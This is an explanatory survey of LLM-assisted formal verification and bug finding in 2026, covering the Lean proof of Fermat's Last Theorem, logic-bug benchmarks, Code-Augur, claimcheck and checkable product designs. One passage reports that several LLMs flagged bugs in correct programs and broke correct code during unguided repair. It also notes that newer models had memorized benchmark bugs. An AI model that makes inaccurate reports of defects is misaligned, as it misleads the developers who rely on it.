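The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are working on proofs for x86, the family of processors in most desktop computers and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a model in Lean and a proof that covers complete runs of an x86 program under Linux. The project began in mid-September 2026, and the first results appeared on October 30.

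The x86 instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V's, and the C standard library adds further difficulty. Anthropic and Theorem used musl, a small version of this library, while Zellic chose glibc, which most Linux systems use. Before a simple C program begins its own work, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V.

For example, the function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V. The version that glibc selected on Zellic's computer has 316, including 45 jumps, because it uses special instructions to compare many characters at once. Zellic had to reason about this code because glibc calls it during start-up.

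Zellic's theorem covers every run of the program that meets the theorem's assumptions. Any run that reaches the main function must end in a specified way. The program may still crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before then, such as what it can print. The theorem assumes that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

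Another assumption is that the processor is the same model as the one in Zellic's test machine. This is a serious restriction because glibc chooses between versions of some functions based on the processor it detects when a program starts, so the same program file can run different instructions on a newer or older computer. For the proof to hold on other processors, it would have to cover every version glibc might choose, or the developers would have to build the program so that it always uses the same one.

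## Looking for logic bugs when nothing signals an error

A clinic's website could be proven never to crash and still show one patient's record to another. Suppose a logged-in patient asks for record 4012, and the program displays it without checking whose record it is. The program reads only its own memory, returns well-formed output and exits normally. But it breaks a rule that everyone at the clinic takes for granted and that may not appear anywhere in the code.

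This is a *logic bug*. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines such bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A tool can look for memory errors in any program because they mean the same thing everywhere. It can't report a double vote until someone states the rule. For the clinic, the rule could be

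for every user u and record r: if the program shows r to u, then u may read r

The difficulty is in defining "may read". If we define it by what the program does, the program can never break the rule. The definition has to come from somewhere else, such as the clinic's policy, a comment, or another part of the program that does check who is asking.

Engineers can sometimes build an oracle. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) recommends comparing a fast algorithm with a slower, simpler one, and considers it part of an engineer's job to make sure a reliable system has an oracle. His example is an old version of a Rust library for searching text. For one pattern, the first match in "zabb" should have been the whole text, but the library returned only "b". A small fuzzer he wrote found this bug and another, though he admits this is weak evidence because he knew what he was looking for. A second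 version of the clinic's website would help only if its programmer knew who is allowed to read what.

### Four methods and 21 old bugs

Anthropic's study compared four ways of using an LLM to find logic bugs:

- **Agentic code review.** The model reads the source code, looks for possible faults and tests its suspicions.
- **Informal correctness proofs.** The model tries to argue that the program always obeys a rule, and a gap in the argument may reveal a bug.
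- **LLM-assisted fuzzing.** The model writes checks, and a fuzzer looks for inputs that fail them.
- **LLM-driven symbolic execution.** The model directs an engine that runs the program on symbolic inputs and looks for values that break a condition.

No proof assistant checks the informal proofs. This matters less than it would if they had to guarantee that the program is correct, because they are used to find suspicious places in the code, and running the program can then confirm a bug.

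*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test, which used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in compression libraries (three in zstd and one in Brotli). The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each repair, without the patch. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the old and repaired versions gave different results. The repaired version served as the oracle, but no repaired version exists for a bug that is still unknown.

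The researchers ran each method three times on each bug. In the blind trials, the model had to work out the rule from the code, while in the informed trials the researchers supplied the rule.

| Method | Found blind | Found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The model found the 13 bugs in the third row by reading the source code, and the symbolic engine confirmed only two of them. The two simplest methods therefore did best. Their blind results differ by only three bugs, which is too few to rank them, especially as 17 of the 21 bugs come from two projects.

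Supplying the rule made a larger difference than choosing between proofs and review. With the same model and code, the number of bugs found rose from 8 to 21 with proofs and from 11 to 20 with review. These gains probably overstate what a team would get from writing down its rules in advance, because the researchers already knew each bug and always supplied the rule that the program broke. A developer who doesn't know the bug may write many rules and still leave out that one.

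Newer models found more of the bugs in blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one and Claude Opus 4.5 found five. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. He also notes that the newer models have memorized some of the old bugs, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Bugs that nobody had reported

A model can't find new bugs from memory. The benchmark runs turned up another 316 bugs in the old versions of the four projects. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

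The researchers also reviewed the code of other software and found a flaw in macOS that let any local user take control of system files. Apple has since fixed it. New hardware protections against memory errors would not have stopped the flaw, because it wasn't a memory error. The researchers also found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, that let firmware change after the chip checked it but before the chip loaded it.

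Informal proofs worked well on two programs that check other programs. Claude found more than a hundred ways in which the logic of the Linux kernel's verifier, which checks whether eBPF programs are safe to run, was unsound. One had been there since 2020. Claude also found several dozen violations of type safety in the Rust compiler. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that the compiler accepts as safe even though the program reads memory it has already released.

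Both checkers have a clear guarantee that no program they accept will do certain things. The model didn't have to guess the rule, which makes this work more like the informed trials, where proofs found every bug. Results were also comparatively easy to confirm, because one accepted program that violates the guarantee is enough. For the Rust example, an existing tool, Miri, reports the misuse of memory. Carlini, who is not a Rust expert, still asked Rust developers to verify the bug before he filed the report. He is holding back other candidates until someone has checked them, to avoid flooding the project with poor reports.

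### False alarms and misunderstood rules

The benchmark did not penalize false alarms. A run could submit up to 1,000 inputs and succeeded if at least one of them worked. The counts in the table therefore show what the methods can find, but not how many false alarms a developer would have to read.

In an earlier project, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers properties of a function from its name, comments and documentation, then generates inputs that might violate them. Using Claude Opus 4.1, it produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. Of the 50 reports the researchers reviewed, 56% described real bugs, but only 32% described real bugs worth reporting. When the model scored its own reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. In a later round, three experts spent about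 an hour on each serious report. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms, but Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, still found that several LLMs consistently reported bugs in programs that had none. When he let them repair programs repeatedly without other guidance, they broke correct programs more often than they fixed faulty ones.

Some inferred rules were very useful. The agent inferred that samples from the Wald probability distribution must be positive, and found that the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative ones. Other rules were reasonable but wrong. The agent reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar. A failed test alone could not show whether the code or the inferred rule was wrong.

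An inferred rule can also be too weak. The sorting test that Maaz and colleagues use to illustrate their method checks only that neighbouring numbers are in order, so the program that returns an empty list would pass it.

### Code-Augur and the assumptions behind "safe"

If an agent reviews some code and reports no bugs, the code may be sound, or the agent may have relied on a false assumption. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *CODE-AUGUR*, present a system that writes such assumptions down so that a fuzzer can attack them. It works as follows:

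1. An agent reads the project and writes a threat model, which lists the inputs an attacker controls and the properties the program must protect.
2. The agent examines the code piece by piece. If a piece looks unsafe, the agent marks it as a possible bug. If it looks safe, the agent inserts an assertion that states why.
3. A fuzzer searches for inputs that break the assertion.
4. An LLM judges each violation. Either it leads to a real bug, or the assertion was too strict and the agent corrects it.
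5. The system reports a bug only if it has an input that triggers it from outside the program, within the powers that the threat model gives an attacker.

One of their examples comes from Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. It stores the number of colour channels in two places, and the two numbers should agree. A function appears to guarantee this, so an agent that reads the code may judge it safe. But the function has a special case that skips the comparison. Code-Augur can insert the assertion

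channels in the pixel format = channels in the colour space

and an input that makes the numbers 13 and 1 breaks it. At that point, the program has only stored two ordinary numbers. The memory error comes much later, in another part of the code, and an ordinary fuzzer would have had no reason to treat the mismatch as progress.

For some numerical assertions, the fuzzer also counts inputs as interesting if they come closer to violating the assertion. If a length must stay below a maximum, for example, inputs that bring it nearer to the maximum count, much as AlphaEvolve's score rewarded cylinders that almost touched. The team used a fuzzer for this step because a second LLM would tend to miss the same unusual cases as the first.

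Luo and colleagues tested Code-Augur on 39 vulnerabilities that the organizers of a US government competition had planted in real projects, and on 24 that developers disclosed between February and April 2026. Each system had four hours per challenge. With two LLMs, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than Claude Code, a general coding agent, and Atlantis, the system that won the competition. The team says the inferred assertions were central to this result. Code-Augur also found 22 new vulnerabilities in widely used projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them.

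### Why fuzzing helped in one study and not the other

Fuzzing with checks written by an LLM found at most one of Anthropic's 21 bugs, but it is an essential part of Code-Augur. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

In the Little CMS example, the broken assumption eventually causes a memory error that standard tools report, so the assertion only has to guide the fuzzer part of the way to that error. A logic bug, however, may never cause a visible error. If the model's check doesn't express the right rule, the fuzzer can run the faulty code repeatedly without reporting anything. Even with the right rule, the fuzzer still has to find an input that breaks it by chance, while a model that has analyzed the code correctly can try to construct one.

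Anthropic and Code-Augur also used fuzzing differently. Anthropic compared fuzzing alone with review, while Code-Augur keeps the agent's review and fuzzes the parts the agent considered safe. Fuzzing can catch some of the mistakes that review makes even if it is a poor replacement for review.

The strength of the model probably matters too. Anthropic's main comparison used Mythos 5, while Code-Augur is meant to get good results from widely available models such as Sonnet and DeepSeek, and was tested with their extended reasoning turned off. A stronger model makes fewer false assumptions for a fuzzer to expose. Running Code-Augur with Mythos 5 on the 21 logic bugs would show how much it helps a stronger model.

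The result of such a comparison can also depend on what people count. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared Google's Fuzzilli, a fuzzer made for JavaScript engines, with Google's BigSleep, an LLM-based system, over six months on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

| What is counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
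| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

The lead switches between the two tools twice. Only about 25% of the bugs they found overlapped, and a separate experiment put the possible overlap at roughly 60%. On either estimate, each tool found bugs that the other would miss, and Groß recommends using both.

Written assertions can also be useful when they find no additional bugs today. A clean review applies to one version of the code, and the next reviewer has to start again. An assertion stays in the program and can fail when someone later changes the code. In gpsd, a program that handles satellite-positioning data, the inferred assertions pointed to an incomplete repair and to the related bugs behind a four-month series of fixes. Such assertions would also strengthen a later proof that the program doesn't crash. But somebody must update them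 when the rules change, and an assertion may still be false even if four hours of fuzzing never violated it.

### Measuring disagreement when there is no rule

When someone asks an LLM for a new program, there may be no old code or comments to infer a rule from. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating several programs from the same request and running them on the same inputs. If two programs give different answers, at least one must be wrong.

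Let E be the chance that a randomly generated program gives the wrong answer on a random input, and let I, the *incoherence*, be the chance that two independently generated programs give different answers on it. Two programs can differ only if the first or the second is wrong, and each is wrong with probability E. So

I ≤ 2E, or equivalently E ≥ I / 2

If the programs disagree 10% of the time, their average error rate is at least 5%. The disagreement rate can be measured without knowing the right answers. By the paper's formula, 299 independent trials without a disagreement give 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 1%. Each trial needs two new programs, which is expensive, so the researchers generate a fixed set and compare those.

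In a test of 16 LLMs on two sets of short programming tasks, disagreement among ten programs per task revealed 69% of the tasks with errors in one set and 66% in the other, with no false alarms. Using 50 programs per task raised the detection rate by eight percentage points. Ranking the models by disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness.

Comparing programs' outputs can raise false alarms if an input has more than one right answer. If the request is to sort people by age and two of them are 30, correct programs may put those two in different orders. The request would have to specify how to break ties, or the comparison would have to accept both orders.

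Mistakes that the programs share are a more serious problem, as they were when LLMs voted on puzzle moves. The table shows how often two programs disagree on one input, depending on whether the wrong programs all give the same wrong answer or all give different ones:

| Share of programs that are wrong | Disagreement if they share one mistake | Disagreement if every mistake is different |
|---|---|---|
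| 10% | 18% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 18% | 99% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the wrong programs all make the same mistake, 18% disagreement can mean that 10% of the programs are wrong or that 90% are. The formula holds in both cases because it only gives a minimum error rate of 9%. If the request for the clinic's website omits who may read a record, every generated program might show any record to any logged-in user, and the measured disagreement would be zero.

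If only some of the programs do this, comparing them reveals a specific case, such as a receptionist who can open a record in three versions but not in the other seven. The engineer would do better to ask the clinic whether receptionists may read such records, and add the answer to the specification, than to take a majority vote.

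## Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and whether a formal statement says what was meant

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Unlike the clinic's rule about patient records, this claim has one agreed meaning, but it was difficult to prove. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months of checking exposed a serious gap, which took him another year to repair. The version published in 1995 is 129 pages long.

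Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematics isn't new. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize a more modern proof, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about the theorem itself from Claude's work, because he was already 99.9% sure that the known proof was right. But Claude's proof is a good example of conventional decomposition, since Claude divided it into lemmas as a mathematician would. A reader can check what it proves by reading four lines.

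### A graph of lemmas

Dozens of Claude agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, built around mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each unit of work, called a card, is one statement. An agent later adds a proof, which can use the statements of other cards, called that card's children. Arrows drawn from each card to its children form a *directed acyclic graph*, in which no path of arrows leads back to where it began.

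A simplified version of the top of the graph needs three children:

1. Every whole number above 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime.
2. The equation has no solution with exponent 4.
3. The equation has no solution whose exponent is an odd prime.

To derive the theorem from these, suppose that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and that n = p · m, where p is 4 or an odd prime. Then

(aᵐ)ᵖ + (bᵐ)ᵖ = (cᵐ)ᵖ

so there would also be a solution with exponent p, which the second or third card rules out.

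The third card needs many child cards. According to Xena, Claude's argument covers primes from 17 upwards, and an earlier Lean proof by other mathematicians covers the smaller ones. The argument turns a supposed solution into an elliptic curve, a curve with a certain kind of cubic equation. It then proves that this curve would have to match a modular form, a highly symmetric function, and that there would also have to be a matching form of an especially simple type. No form of that type exists, so there is no solution.

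### Why Lean can check each card alone

The short derivation above uses only the statements on the three cards, not their proofs, so Lean can check it before the third card is proved. In the textbook translation, agents started on a statement only after finishing everything it depended on, but here they could work on all levels at once. Two of the deepest parts of the Fermat proof were still incomplete on the last evening. When an agent proved the last open card, everything above it was complete within seconds.

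These separate checks establish the theorem if every card has a valid proof and the graph has no loops. In a loop, card A could rely on card B while B relied on A, and both could be false. If there are no loops, the cards at the bottom rely on no others, so their proofs show that they are true. The cards that rely only on those are also true, and so on up to the top.

Lean checks the steps that join the parts in the same way as the parts themselves. If an agent splits a card into child cards that don't together imply it, Lean rejects the proof of the parent card.

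A false lemma has no valid proof, but agents can waste days looking for one. Other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* quotes from some of these reviews. In one, an agent had approved a lemma that relied on cancelling r from r · f = r · g to get f = g. This can fail for the objects in question, just as it fails on a twelve-hour clock, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. A second agent objected, and the first found its mistake and corrected the review. A different false lemma had also passed one review, but another agent computed a case that the reviewer had only argued about and found a counterexample.

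The graph also helped the agents keep track of the project. In earlier attempts without Prove2Me, they soon lost track of it and stopped working together effectively. According to Anthropic, the platform kept statements and proofs in separate files, which made compiling faster, and gave each statement a description in ordinary language so that agents could search for results to reuse.

Proving each card in isolation made the whole proof hard to maintain or learn from, though this doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude found that about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Building the whole proof takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and after an update to Lean, 19% of the proof files needed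 individual repairs. Buzzard still plans to write a version of the modern proof that people can explore.

### Four lines to read

People wrote the statement of the theorem, and Claude's agents did the rest, partly by adapting files from two earlier projects. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reproduces the statement, which takes up four lines of Lean. In ordinary notation, it is

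for all n, a, b, c in ℕ: if n ≥ 3 and a, b, c > 0, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards. In the Lean version, the first line names the theorem. The second introduces n and the assumption that it is at least 3, the third introduces a, b and c and the assumption that they are positive, and the fourth is the conclusion.

If the author had forgotten the assumption that a is positive, then a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 would be a solution. The statement would be too strong to be true, so every attempt to prove it would fail, and those failures could reveal the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the mistake only makes the proof easier. If the author had added the assumption that a = b, the theorem would cover only the equation 2aⁿ = cⁿ, which is much easier to rule out. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement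 would notice the mistake.

Besides the statement, a reader has to trust three other things:

- **The definitions it uses.** Here these are the whole numbers, addition, powers and order, which come from Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib.
- **The axioms.** These are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. The Fermat proof uses Lean's three standard ones, as Mathlib does.
- **The checker.** This is mainly Lean's kernel.

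The mark "Proved" on Prove2Me didn't yet establish all this, because the platform checked each card separately. Minutes after the last card closed, a Claude agent told the team to describe the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built them as a single Lean project. They set the build to fail if the final theorem used any other axiom or if any proof contained "sorry", Lean's marker for a gap.

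Next, they ran a tool called comparator, which confirmed that the theorem matched a statement in a separate reference file and rechecked the whole proof with Lean's kernel. A second kernel, written in Rust by other programmers, also accepted every step. Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself, with the same result. The build also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's, so a mistake in Claude's wording could have weakened the result only if Mathlib's version was wrong too.

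Five days after the announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed why people should look at a proof's axioms. The security company's proof is a few lines long, and Lean 4.33.1 displayed it with the usual blue check marks. It exploited a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean's native_decide command accepts the results of compiled code as facts, so the company could prove that the same result was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

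The kernel had no bug. A user who asked Lean to list the axioms behind the false proof would have seen a fourth one, added by native_decide. That axiom makes the compiler part of the trusted base. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Claude's proof doesn't use this axiom, so the trick is no reason to doubt it.

### Definitions in the middle of a proof

Most of the 13 million lines concern objects that don't appear in the final statement, such as modular forms. Claude could have defined some of these objects wrongly and still have proved the theorem. Suppose Claude proves that a solution to Fermat's equation would give a "blue" curve, and also proves that no curve is blue. If both proofs are valid, the equation has no solution, whatever "blue" means.

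Readers who want to reuse an intermediate result need to know what its terms mean. Asher compared parts of the Lean code with the papers behind them and found several differences. For example, one paper defines an elliptic curve as modular if it satisfies any of three equivalent geometric conditions, while the Lean code requires certain numbers calculated from the curve to match the coefficients of a modular form. Mathematicians know that these definitions are connected, but Asher found no Lean proof of the connection. Other results cover only the special case needed for Fermat's theorem, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

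Asher used one AI agent to compare the paper and the code part by part, and a second to challenge the first agent's report by checking it against both. The agents found no mathematical error in either, but the comparison showed how much work it takes to find out what a formal definition means. Readers can skip this work for the final theorem.

### When the statement is a thousand lines long

Most verification targets take longer to state than Fermat's Last Theorem. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct used Claude to formalize VEIL, a method that adds privacy to certain cryptographic proofs. With VEIL, someone can convince others that a computation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. VEIL's security rested on thirty pages of new arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed.

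Claude wrote the proofs mostly on its own. The whole project took the team one to two times as long as writing the paper, while experts often need ten times as long to formalize a proof by hand. Most of the human work went into the definitions and theorem statements, which the team revised dozens of times. To know what Lean had proved, a reader may have to check about a thousand lines, because even a basic term like "interactive protocol" needs a definition. Claude couldn't find a good definition for that term, so the team designed it themselves.

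Some mistakes in the statements were easy to overlook. Claude sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there is", as in these two sentences:

- For every lock, there is a key that opens it.
- There is a key that opens every lock.

The second sentence is much stronger, because it requires a master key. If the paper claims that a master key exists but the Lean statement requires only a key for each lock, Lean will accept a proof of less than the paper claims. With the opposite mistake, the Lean statement can be impossible to prove even though the paper's claim is true.

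Claude also defined cheaters that were too weak. VEIL has to prevent a dishonest participant from convincing others of something false. In Claude's definition, the cheater at a given round didn't know everything a real one would have learned by then. A theorem about these weaker cheaters could be true even if a real cheater could break the system.

The attempt to formalize the proof revealed that a claim in the paper itself was too strong. The paper stated that VEIL's privacy was perfect in a certain setting, meaning that a conversation using the private data would have exactly the same probabilities as one invented without it. In fact, the probabilities could differ by a tiny amount, though this had no practical effect on VEIL.

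The team found most of the problems in the Lean statements only after Claude built a page showing each English theorem beside its Lean version. Dalal recommends making such a page early. Next time, he would also write the definitions and statements by hand and leave only the proofs to the LLM.

### What the lean-zip theorem covers

A short statement can also mislead if people expect it to cover more than it does. One of the main theorems about lean-zip, the verified compression library in which kirancodes found a bug in Lean's runtime, is

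decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for all data under one gigabyte and every compression level. This is almost as easy to read as Fermat's theorem. But it concerns decompression only for files that the library itself compressed, and an attacker can supply a file that no compressor would ever produce.

To test the library on such files, kirancodes had Claude attack it without revealing that it was verified. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't assume there was nothing to find. Sixteen fuzzers tried more than 105 million inputs over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code. This is partly because Lean's own rules for programs prevent many memory errors, even in code without a correctness theorem.

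Both bugs they found were in code the proof didn't cover, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either one. The file listed a false, enormous size for its compressed data. The part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything, didn't compare that size with the size of the file itself. If the listed size was a few billion gigabytes, the program ran out of memory and crashed.

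The largest possible size, 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, exposed the bug in the runtime. Lean adds 24 bytes for its own records when it reserves memory, but its 64-bit numbers start again from 0 at 2⁶⁴. Hence

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read far more data into them. The archive code would have blocked both attacks if it had checked the claimed size, though other Lean programs could still run into the runtime bug. A specification of the archive code should require that check, but lean-zip had no such specification.

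### Turning a lemma back into English

An LLM can translate formal statements back into ordinary language for people who struggle to read them. Claimcheck, a small tool from February 2026, does this for lemmas in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. In *New open tool*, from the developers' newsletter, fernanda uses "intent gap" to mean the difference between what a proof guarantees and what people wanted it to guarantee.

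Suppose a vote-counting program must give the same result whatever order the ballots are in. Someone offers a lemma that adding a new ballot at the front of the list gives the same result as adding it at the end. The lemma is weaker than the requirement, though the two sound alike and Dafny may well prove the lemma. It only allows a ballot to move from one end of the list to the other. Starting from Ann, Ben, Cat, such moves can produce Ben, Cat, Ann and Cat, Ann, Ben, but not Ann, Cat, Ben. A program could therefore satisfy the lemma and still give a different result for Ann, Cat, Ben.

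According to Socket's *claimcheck*, a page with the developers' documentation, the tool checks such a pair in two passes:

1. One LLM translates the lemma into English without seeing the requirement.
2. Another LLM compares this translation with the requirement and either confirms the match or disputes it.

In the ballot example, the first pass should produce something like "adding a ballot first or last makes no difference", and the second should show that this doesn't cover every order. The first LLM isn't given the requirement because a reader who expects a lemma to mean "any order" can easily read that meaning into it.

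The developers tested the tool on 36 pairs from five small projects. They had deliberately made the lemma inadequate in eight of them, for example by making it always true or narrowing what it covered. They also tried a single prompt that asked for both passes, and the general coding agent Claude Code, which saw everything at once.

| Method | Correct judgements | Accuracy | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
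| Two separate passes | 104 of 108, over three runs | 96.3% | 108 seconds |
| One prompt | 31 of 36 | 86.1% | 353 seconds |
| Claude Code | 25 of 36 | 69.4% | 693 seconds |

These results are promising, but the sample is very small. The two-pass method made between one and two mistakes per run on average, and the single prompt made five. A tool that confirmed every pair without reading it would score 28 of 36, or 78%, which is better than Claude Code. The overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the inadequate lemmas got through. If all four of the two-pass method's mistakes were on inadequate lemmas, it missed four of 24 across all runs. The methods also differed in which models they used and how many lemmas they handled at once, among other things, so hiding the requirement may not explain the whole improvement.

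Even a faithful translation of a lemma may not be enough. In one example from the documentation, the requirement is that a counter is never negative. The lemma states that if a condition called Inv holds for the counter, the counter is at least 0. Someone also has to prove that Inv always holds while the program runs. If Inv were mistakenly defined so that no number satisfied it, the lemma would be true but useless. A reviewer therefore needs to read the definition of Inv as well as the lemma.

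### What model-written answer keys leave out

LLMs also write simpler specifications, such as answer keys and test suites. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models judge a single answer with how well they write down what counts as right. In one task, a model saw a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit.

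Suppose the list is book, lamp, letter, stone, tree and coffee, and the model's key is book, letter and coffee. Every word in the key is right, so a reviewer who reads only the key will find nothing wrong. The reviewer has to read the original list to notice that "tree" is missing. In a test with planted mistakes, models noticed a wrong extra item six to seven times as often as a missing one.

Chen and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 1, with both missing and wrongly included items lowering the score. As the models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, their scores for judging words rose from 0.60 to 0.77, and their scores for listing them from 0.26 to 0.48. But the same models scored about 0.99 when asked for a short program that tests the rule. Someone who needs an answer key should therefore ask for such a program, if one can be written, and use it to produce the list.

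These models were fairly small, and they answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the difference between judging and listing almost disappeared on the word task. Reasoning was less reliable for test suites, where it helped one model but not GPT-5.1.

A programming task usually has no such simple rule, because there are many ways to write a correct program. The researchers asked models to write tests from a description and a few examples. The models' test suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, often because they required something that wasn't in the description. An engineer who relied on such an incomplete checker would keep rejecting correct programs.

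The researchers reduced this problem by running each suite on a program they knew to be correct and discarding the suite if the program failed. Before this check, the suites wrongly rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs. Afterward, they rejected at most 5%. But only 5% to 39% of the suites passed the check. Most of the others had good test inputs but wrong expected outputs. When the researchers replaced the expected outputs with a correct program's outputs, they got 3 to 11 times as many usable suites, which still caught about 94% of wrong programs.

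This repair uses the correct program as an oracle. It suits a teacher who has one solution and wants to grade others, but not a team writing the first version of a program. That team can still work out a few answers by hand and discard any suite that rejects them.

### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

The Fermat proof and Succinct's experience both support the view that proofs have become easy to produce compared with specifications. Mathematicians expected the Fermat formalization to take years, and Claude finished it in 11 days. For VEIL, people spent most of their time on the part that Lean couldn't check. Tolmach and Klaus make the same argument about software. In their example, the head of Claude Code used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software library, and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this a good way to find bugs, but point out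 that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct, which also depends on the model and the specification.

But models can also make specifications easier to check. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) used small tests to find and automatically repair gaps in specifications that AI agents had written for the algorithms in a well-known textbook. For a sorting program, such a test could require a proof, from the specification alone, that the input 3, 1, 2 must give 1, 2, 3. If the specification only requires the output to be in order, the proof fails. An ordinary test might miss this gap, since the program may sort correctly even though its specification doesn't require it to.

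Claimcheck, Asher's two agents and the reviewers in the Fermat project all helped by comparing a formal statement with another source, whether a requirement, a paper or a calculated example. This eases the bottleneck, but only if the other source contains the missing fact. If nobody at the clinic has decided whether receptionists may read patient records, translating the specification into English and back won't settle the question.

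Concrete examples may be the most useful aid in checking long specifications like VEIL's. A reviewer could describe a cheater who waits for a message in the first round and uses it in the third, then try to express that strategy in the formal definition. If the definition gives the cheater no place to store the message, the cheater it describes is too weak. An LLM can suggest many such strategies, and a cryptographer can judge one of them much faster than they can review a thousand lines of Lean.

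## Long reports turned into claims, sources and changes

A revenue figure, a lesson plan or a medical opinion usually has no formal statement that Lean could check. A person decides whether to accept it, and is often responsible for that decision. How much work the decision takes depends on what the AI system provides with its answer.

Developers often say their AI product is too hard to evaluate. In *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, Husain (2026) treats this as a sign of bad design, because output that developers struggle to check is often hard for users to check too. He advises companies on evaluation and gives before-and-after sketches of three products he worked on, using made-up data. His design advice comes from practice, and he doesn't report a trial measuring how much time the new designs save or how many errors they expose.

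### Three redesigned products

The first product is a data agent, which answers business questions by finding data and running queries. In the original design, a user asks for a product's net revenue last quarter and gets only a number, $4.21 million. To check it, the user has to find the data, choose a definition of net revenue and redo the calculation.

In the new design, the number comes with its definition (gross sales minus returns and discounts), the query that produced it and a link to the earlier analysis that the agent adapted. The agent also lists what it couldn't verify. The quarter's returns haven't loaded yet, so the $0.7 million deducted for them is an estimate. 183 of the 12,480 customers appear in the billing records but not in the customer database. The user now has to check whether the definition fits the question, whether the query follows the definition and whether the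 gaps matter.

The missing returns clearly affect net revenue. If they come to $1.0 million, net revenue is $3.91 million. The agent also breaks the total down by region. The four regions add up to $4.21 million, but this check can't reveal a bad estimate because the regional figures come from the same data.

A second product writes physical education lessons to fit a teacher's class length and equipment. Originally, the teacher had to judge a whole new plan. The redesigned planner starts from a plan that 14 schools already use and marks two changes. It shortens the warm-up to fit a 45-minute class and uses fewer stations and balls to match the equipment. The teacher decides whether the existing plan suits the class, then accepts or rejects each change.

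This works only if the unmarked parts still fit. In Husain's sketch, the teacher has 12 cones and 6 balls, but the equipment list also includes three station markers, which appear in neither marked change. Spare cones might work as markers, but a teacher who reads only the changes won't notice the mismatch. A program could compare the two equipment lists and check that the three timed parts of the lesson add up to 45 minutes.

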